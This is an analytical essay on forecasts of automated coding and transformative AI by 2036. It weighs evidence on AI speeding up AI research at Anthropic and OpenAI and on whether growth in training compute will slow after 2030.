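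A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can code without people. If engineers with AI work 20 times as fast but the AI can do nothing without them, a company that fired them would produce nothing. The reply was that AI is already taking over coding work gradually, so the speed-up is a fair indicator of how much remains to be automated. This assumes that the tasks left to engineers keep shrinking, which they would not if a few, such as deciding what to build, stayed beyond AI's reach while the rest got faster.

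The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to capability. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each forecaster guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. But revenue can also grow because a company gains customers or devotes more of its chips to serving them. The forecasters allowed for this by assuming that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold. Another reader thought revenue was the least trustworthy anchor, since much of it came from trial projects and from purchases that suppliers had financed.

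Kokotajlo got similar dates for AC from all three anchors, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The anchors use different data, but he chose the endpoint for each, and none of the endpoints has ever been observed. The similar dates are therefore better evidence that his beliefs are consistent than that AC will arrive around then.

### Probabilities for 2036

The forecasters' overall views in August 2026, after adjusting the model's output, were:

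| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Over 90% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | About 81% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | At least 57% |

Halstead's model gave AC a 70% probability by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The figures in the last column are linear interpolations, between 80% in 2035 and 90% in 2050 for Halstead, and between the median and 90th percentile for Lifland. More of Lifland's probability between those two points probably falls in the earlier years, so his 57% is a minimum.

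AC falls well short of TAI, so the figures for SAR and TED-AI matter more. Kokotajlo's version of the model with the uplift anchor gave a 90% probability of SAR by September 2036, according to figures a reader quoted from the AI Futures Project's forecast site. His overall median for TED-AI was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027.

Halstead's probability for TED-AI by the end of 2036 must be at least 35%. To allow for AI that speeds up chip research and production, Halstead limited the time from AC to TED-AI in each run to two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal chances of each. Runs with a two-year limit reach TED-AI by the end of 2036 if AC arrives by January 2035, which has an 80% chance. Runs with a five-year limit do so if AC arrives by the end of 2031, which has at least a 60% chance. Each group is a quarter of all runs, so these two groups alone add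 at least 20 and 15 percentage points to the total probability.

Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035 at the start of 2026, and the April revision moved it to about mid-2033. Both medians imply a probability above 50% by the end of 2036. The model's own median in January 2026 was later, around mid-2036. Lifland chose an earlier date because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

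In 2021, he roughly shared Karnofsky's view and put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at slightly more than 10%. According to the AI Futures Project, he was at about 20% by July 2022, after AI had done much better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. His probability passed 50% before AI had automated any large part of AI research.

All of the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The April 2025 model also excluded wars, pandemics and serious supply-chain disruption. A reader who accepts Halstead's 81% for AC but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2036 would have an overall probability of 61%. To get below 10% through a slowdown alone, she would need to be about 88% sure of one that long.

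In November 2026, evidence of faster AI progress at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to forecast, on the same assumption, that SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

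## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The forecast for 2027 depends on how much using AI speeds up AI research. Controlled experiments measure only how long a programmer takes to complete one task. The broadest measurement comes from inside a single company, which has kept most of the evidence secret.

### Randomised trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects on which they had typically worked for five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved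 them 20%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half had worked with the AI code editor before, and they knew their large codebases unusually well. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These savings mean that the returning programmers worked 1.22 times as fast with AI and the new recruits 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include no effect.

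METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some people refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. A trial that loses the tasks where AI helps most will understate the benefit by an unknown amount, and METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

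### Code output and staff surveys

Anthropic has reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Kwa (2026) calculates that if AI multiplies researchers' code output by M without helping with anything else, their productivity rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of their time they used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 2.8.

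The estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If the other work were a severe bottleneck, researchers would have moved time away from coding, and AI would have had to speed up coding far more than eightfold to produce eight times as much code. The two effects nearly cancel, so the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions.

The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines as those without it for the same kind of task. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the productivity gain falls to about twofold. Kwa estimates a 2.5-fold gain and notes that researchers may also write code they barely need because AI makes it easy and fun.

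Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. According to Cotra, they now informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, up from fourfold in the spring. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, included in a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and found the results to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff are making the same error, the real gain is about eightfold, but nobody knows whether an error measured in early 2025 still applies.

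### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses the company's internal data to examine whether its models are improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow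 down.

METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

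With models from all developers included, the acceleration is only 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case Anthropic's scores would be the better guide.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at the company reported "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

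The table shows the labour uplift each acceleration requires if, as before, algorithms supply half of normal progress and labour and compute have equal weight in research. The calculation attributes 80% of the extra speed to AI in every row and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Growth in scores relative to the earlier rate | Speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
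|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (all developers) | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 1.5× (low end of the interval for Anthropic) | 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9× (central estimate for Anthropic) | 1.7× | 2.4× | 6× |
| 2.8× (high end of the interval for Anthropic) | 2.4× | 3.9× | 15× |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from code output is close to the top row, while the twelvefold gain reported by staff is near the bottom one. Most of the gain in code output also came late. In the last quarter of 2025, output per person was only 2.5 times its old level. Kwa's simple formula converts that to a productivity gain of 1.6, enough to make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. The eightfold output of the following spring would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. If scores really rose 1.9 times as fast over the whole year, AI must have helped with much more than coding, or something other than AI caused a good part of the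 acceleration. Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments explains much of it, and METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle that question.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that this had happened, and it states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as withholding information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material:

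- intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks
- forecasts for future models

The redactions weaken some parts of the finding more than others. METR published the capability scores, so outsiders can fit their own trends to them. But METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are not public, as Cotra points out, and neither is its analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. Forecasters most need to know what caused the acceleration and whether it will last, but they have to trust METR's judgement on both, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

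One reason to give that judgement some weight is that METR had expected much less acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress Kwa also uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Another reason is that METR disclosed facts that reflect badly on the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, and one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from the company.

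Anthropic's private figures also suggest that AI is speeding up AI research. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Brinsa complains that the public wording hid how close the estimate was to two.

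The threshold matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. Under that policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this definition. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

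### A jump or a steeper slope

Faster growth in capability over one year can come from a single move to a larger model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models. The gain from such a move has little to do with AI helping the company's researchers, and it does not recur every few months.

Public models alone fit fairly well with a one-time jump at Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone could read them this way, but he thinks the internal models that METR added to the chart rule it out. Adding those models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

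A version with both a jump and a steeper slope is still consistent with the extra data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches the points quite well. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same underlying model, so they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

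The difference matters for the next few years. Growth at 1.6 times the old rate would still be a large change, but the evidence for it covers only about half a year after the jump, which is a short time for measuring a trend. Epoch AI also found an earlier acceleration in three of the four capability measures it studied, apparently because of reasoning models. That shift began within METR's baseline period, so it doesn't explain the rise since October 2025. But another improvement in training could have had a similar effect, and the public evidence could not distinguish it from automated research.

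### How often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives figures for the individual tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share that agents completed without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
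|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, although the heaviest agent users among its researchers run up $23,000 a day in agent costs.

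These rates can be used to estimate a time horizon on real research work, assuming that tasks in each band take about as long as the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, or 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through each month's two success rates, reaches 50% at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. By this estimate, the horizon doubled about every five months.

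The October figure is about one eighteenth of GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week on METR's own tasks, which is close to Greenblatt's factor of 20 between test tasks and real ones. For forecasts to 2036, the growth rate matters more than this gap. At one doubling every five months, the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about four years, late in 2030. Naam found much slower growth between June and October, so the pace within these seven months was probably uneven. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate may have risen partly because they learned which tasks suit AI, but if they began delegating harder work, the agents improved more than the figures show.

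### Tests of open-ended research

All of this evidence concerns tasks with a clear goal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of a researcher's job that lack one, by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference.

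The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents showed poor judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the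 research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to improve agents by training them against a reviewer that reliably recognises good work. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

The same problems appeared in a repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Still, two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) also found that agents were weak at open-ended research.

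AI could nearly double the speed of progress at Anthropic even though it failed to produce one acceptable paper. Under Tadepalli's limit, AI that does unlimited work on half of the research tasks can raise total labour about sixfold, which is the increase that the central estimate for Anthropic requires. The AI could do the engineering half while people choose the questions and decide when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Much of it may consist of improving results on a known measure step by step, which suits today's agents.

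This combination would still limit the acceleration. If AI can never do more than half of the tasks, labour uplift stops at about six, and overall progress settles at no more than 1.7 times its old speed. Further acceleration depends on agents acquiring the judgement they lacked in these tests.

### The AI Futures Project's November revision

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts and cited the report as their largest single reason. They estimated the speed-up due to AI at 1.7, which by their reckoning puts the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's figures give about the same number if scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

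Their own model had implied a much smaller speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled the speed of coding, with the gain above normal speed doubling every five months. By November, that would have made coding about 2.5 times as fast as normal. Even if AI helped equally with every other part of research, overall progress would have been only about 1.3 times as fast under the simple assumptions used above. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require an uplift of nearly six, which very few of the model's runs reached so early. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

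They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
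| A toy model by Davidson, if software progress can sustain itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because, in a typical run that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Kirgis and colleagues' agents fell far short of that, though they ran on an older model. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower than in a typical run that matches only the November figure.

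Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, each of the forecasters now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

Filtering treats an uncertain measurement as exact. Suppose 4% of a model's runs have a speed-up of 1.7 and the other 96% have a speed-up of 1.2. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely in the fast runs as in the slow ones, the fast runs should get 29% of the weight, whereas filtering gives them all of it. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely for them to get half. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, which is about 1.2 after removing the part not due to AI, so the evidence may well be weaker than that.

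The 4% was too confident, however. Corrections to the AI Futures Project's earlier model had moved its main date by about three years. A forecaster who allowed for such errors would have given a 1.7-fold speed-up a higher probability from the start and would now move further towards the fast runs. The other methods in the table avoid the filter, but most of them extrapolate data about Anthropic, some of it reported by its own staff, so they don't provide five separate confirmations.

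A forecast of SAR in 2027 depends on the acceleration being large, mostly due to AI, and still growing, but a forecast for 2036 depends on much less. A reader who rejects METR's finding completely still has the August forecasts, which all put the chance of the Automated Coder by the end of 2036 above 50%. Doubting the evidence from Anthropic is not in itself a reason to go lower. Evidence that agents had stopped improving at research judgement would be a better reason, but the published tests cover too short a period to show that.

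## Whether compute growth will slow after 2030

AI agents have improved while companies were rapidly adding computing power, and all three kinds of model depend on how long that growth lasts. In the Direct Approach, more compute brings the largest training run closer to the amount required for transformative AI. In Davidson's model and *GATE*, progress also depends on compute for experiments and for running AI in place of researchers, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. Extrapolations of METR's time horizons don't use compute as an input, but companies' compute grew exponentially throughout the period the data cover.

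Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another ten years at that rate would multiply it by nearly ten million. Computing power per dollar grows about 30% a year, which would supply a factor of 14. Companies would have to get the remaining factor of about 700,000 by spending more, training for longer or taking chips from other work. World output is only about a hundred times what they now spend on AI chips and data centres, so the trend must slow before 2036 unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

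### Spending

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their compute faster than the rest of the industry by using a growing share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the total, which is already growing more slowly than it was. According to Epoch AI, the computing power the industry adds each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

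To keep quadrupling the leading companies' compute each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI expects that spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $16 trillion in 2031 and $128 trillion in 2034, roughly equal to today's world output. Only an economy that AI had already transformed could pay for this, so the spending limit would slow compute growth in scenarios where transformative AI arrives late.

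Spending is still rising. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the market analysts TrendForce that capital spending by nine large cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, will rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and another 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Not all of this spending is on AI. If the total kept growing by 60% a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, or around 5% of world output.

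The companies can no longer pay for this growth from their own income. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at the five largest American cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders have been willing to make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have lent nearly all of the $50 billion. The largest loan, $34.5 billion, funds the purchase of Google's AI chips for Anthropic to lease. The chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying.

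Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the arrangement depends on suppliers rich enough to guarantee the debt. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the part of the loan that Broadcom did not back and 5.75% on most of the rest. The first deal covers slightly more than 1 gigawatt (GW) of AI systems, but Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. Similar guarantees on all of that would expose Broadcom to losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

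### Epoch's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the largest training run could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each physical limit would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time.

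| Limit | Supply for one training run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from many sites across the United States | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in computation and communication | — | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

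The last limit arises because larger networks need more sequential steps, which adding chips doesn't shorten. If training runs reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030 and kept quadrupling each year, they would hit this limit between late 2032 and mid-2035.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 GW, even with more efficient chips and a longer training period. The largest AI data centre had a capacity of about 1.1 GW in the spring of 2026. According to Epoch, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch's June 2026 list of planned sites implies slower growth, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling about every ten months. But developers can spread a run over several sites, and OpenAI expects to have more than 10 GW in total in 2027,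 up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

Chips look less scarce than they did in 2024. By the study's figures, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs just over 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the industry had sold in total by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts recent growth in world capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, world capacity would pass 400 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, and the run would use about a twentieth of it.

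However, AI companies also need these chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. A company that can sell every token its chips generate gives up more revenue by using them for training than a company with spare chips would.

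The supply of text is harder to expand. In 2024, Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. Images, audio and video might triple the data available. The top of Epoch's range also assumes that developers can reuse much of this material several times. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that natural text will run out around the end of the decade, just as growth in compute slows.

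The 2024 conclusion about feasibility has held up, but developers may choose not to train on that scale. The largest run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from the end of 2026. Kaplan thinks staying at the frontier may take far less compute.

### Chip factories after 2030

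Predictions that compute growth will slow around 2030 mostly concern the supply of chipmaking machines. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, expects a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The power capacity of the world's AI data centres used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. The forecast expects annual growth to slow to 1.25-fold by 2031. Capacity would still rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Running at full power, those data centres would use more than three quarters as much electricity in a year as the United States generated in 2023.

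Compute grows faster than electricity use because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that improvement at 28% a year, so if electricity use grows 1.25-fold a year, compute grows about 1.6-fold. By the same calculation, today's 2.2-fold growth in electricity use implies 2.8-fold growth in compute, close to the 2.6-fold that Epoch measured.

The forecast build-out is affordable if investors remain willing to fund it. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so another 340 GW would cost about $13 trillion, or slightly more than $2 trillion a year over six years. That is not far above the spending TrendForce expects in 2027.

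It is less clear whether the factories can deliver that much. Europe 2031 calculates that the world's EUV machines could produce chips for 390–430 GW between 2026 and 2031 if half their capacity went to AI. The energy analysts at Enverus estimate that AI used 20–25% of EUV output in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the same machines would yield only 230–260 GW. Enverus's base case is lower still, with AI chip production of 25 GW in 2030 and a range of 18 to 35 GW. But a fixed 30% share looks too low, because AI companies should be able to outbid phone and laptop makers for EUV capacity if the chips are worth as much to them as current spending suggests.

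### Longer lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would grow more slowly because larger projects have longer lead times (the time from planning a project to using it). Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are more likely to fund it in stages, waiting to see what each one earns before funding the next. That wait gets longer as the stages get larger.

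| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

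At the time of Epoch's estimate, OpenAI had slightly over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If the trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would move the date to around 2035.

An increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 factors of ten, so the last project's lead time is less than two years longer than today's. Epoch's five-year delay is longer because the waits add up across stages. Companies would lose much less time if they ordered each stage before seeing the returns on the last. Epoch also acknowledged that lead times might lengthen only half as fast as it assumed, and that a determined builder can finish sooner. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas projects of that size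 typically take one to two years.

Companies have since invested much more boldly than the argument assumed. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. In 2025, Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. In its June 2026 list, Epoch expected Hyperion to become the world's largest AI data centre in January 2028, though the site will have no computing power running before 2027.

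If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, building that capacity will have cost about $460 billion at Epoch's price per gigawatt. One more doubling would bring it close to a trillion dollars, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, which is earlier than even the unadjusted trend. (The comparison is loose. OpenAI rents its data centres, and the $15 billion figure for 2025 must count compute more narrowly, because at $38 billion a gigawatt it would not have paid for the capacity OpenAI already used at the end of 2024.)

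These events cast more doubt on the 2035 date than on the argument behind it. Data centres were quicker to build than Epoch feared, but the longest delays come from building new chip factories, and those delays matter only once companies are buying all the chips that existing factories can make. Europe 2031 expects that to happen around the end of the decade.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

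Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how METR's trend would respond. They assume that an AI agent's time horizon depends on effective training compute. Algorithms improve according to the Jones equation, with compute for experiments as the only input to research. After a while, algorithmic efficiency then grows r times as fast as that compute, where r is the return to research. If companies divide compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the result is

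growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which under this model can only happen if ε is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues give values of about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for r, which yield an exponent of 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.89, or 3.4, and doubles about every seven months, as it did in METR's original data. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

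Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers train all the models in a family with nearly the same methods, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within families, and 95% after adjusting for the split of each model's compute between size and data. The horizons levelled off slightly for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families.

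The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute also diminish, as the slight levelling off suggests, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

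Their dates are already too late. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At the pace since 2023, the horizon would reach a working month, two doublings further, by the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. A slowdown matters more for the longer horizons that forecasters associate with automating research, especially on ordinary work, where models' horizons are much shorter.

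The table below shows when the task horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, if growth slows at the end of 2028. The starting point is a horizon of two hours at the end of 2026, which is a twentieth of the measured horizon and matches Greenblatt's estimate for real software work.

| Growth rate of compute after 2028 | Horizon doubles every 131 days until then | Horizon doubles every 196 days until then |
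|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Mid-2030 | Spring 2032 |
| Half as high | Early 2032 | Autumn 2035 |
| A quarter as high | Spring 2035 | 2042 |

If unchanged growth means that compute quadruples every year, then it doubles every year at half that rate and grows 1.4-fold at a quarter of it. Europe 2031 gives a figure between these for 2031, about 1.6-fold. The task horizon would fail to reach the required length by 2036 only if compute growth fell to about that level soon after 2028 and the faster progress since 2023 also turned out to be temporary.

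### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues' formula treats compute for experiments as the only input to research, so adding researchers, whether people or machines, makes no difference. This rules out self-sustaining software progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model holds only until software progress can sustain itself, if it ever does.

In a version of the model that also counts human researchers, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on compute, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of the task horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The number of researchers, which has been growing 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, doesn't rise fast enough to make up for the slower growth in compute.

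AI researchers would multiply much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, so that labour grows with both the supply of chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. Write g for the growth rate of compute and a for that of algorithmic efficiency. With the same weights and r at 0.95,

a = 0.95 × [0.33 × g + 0.67 × (g + a)]

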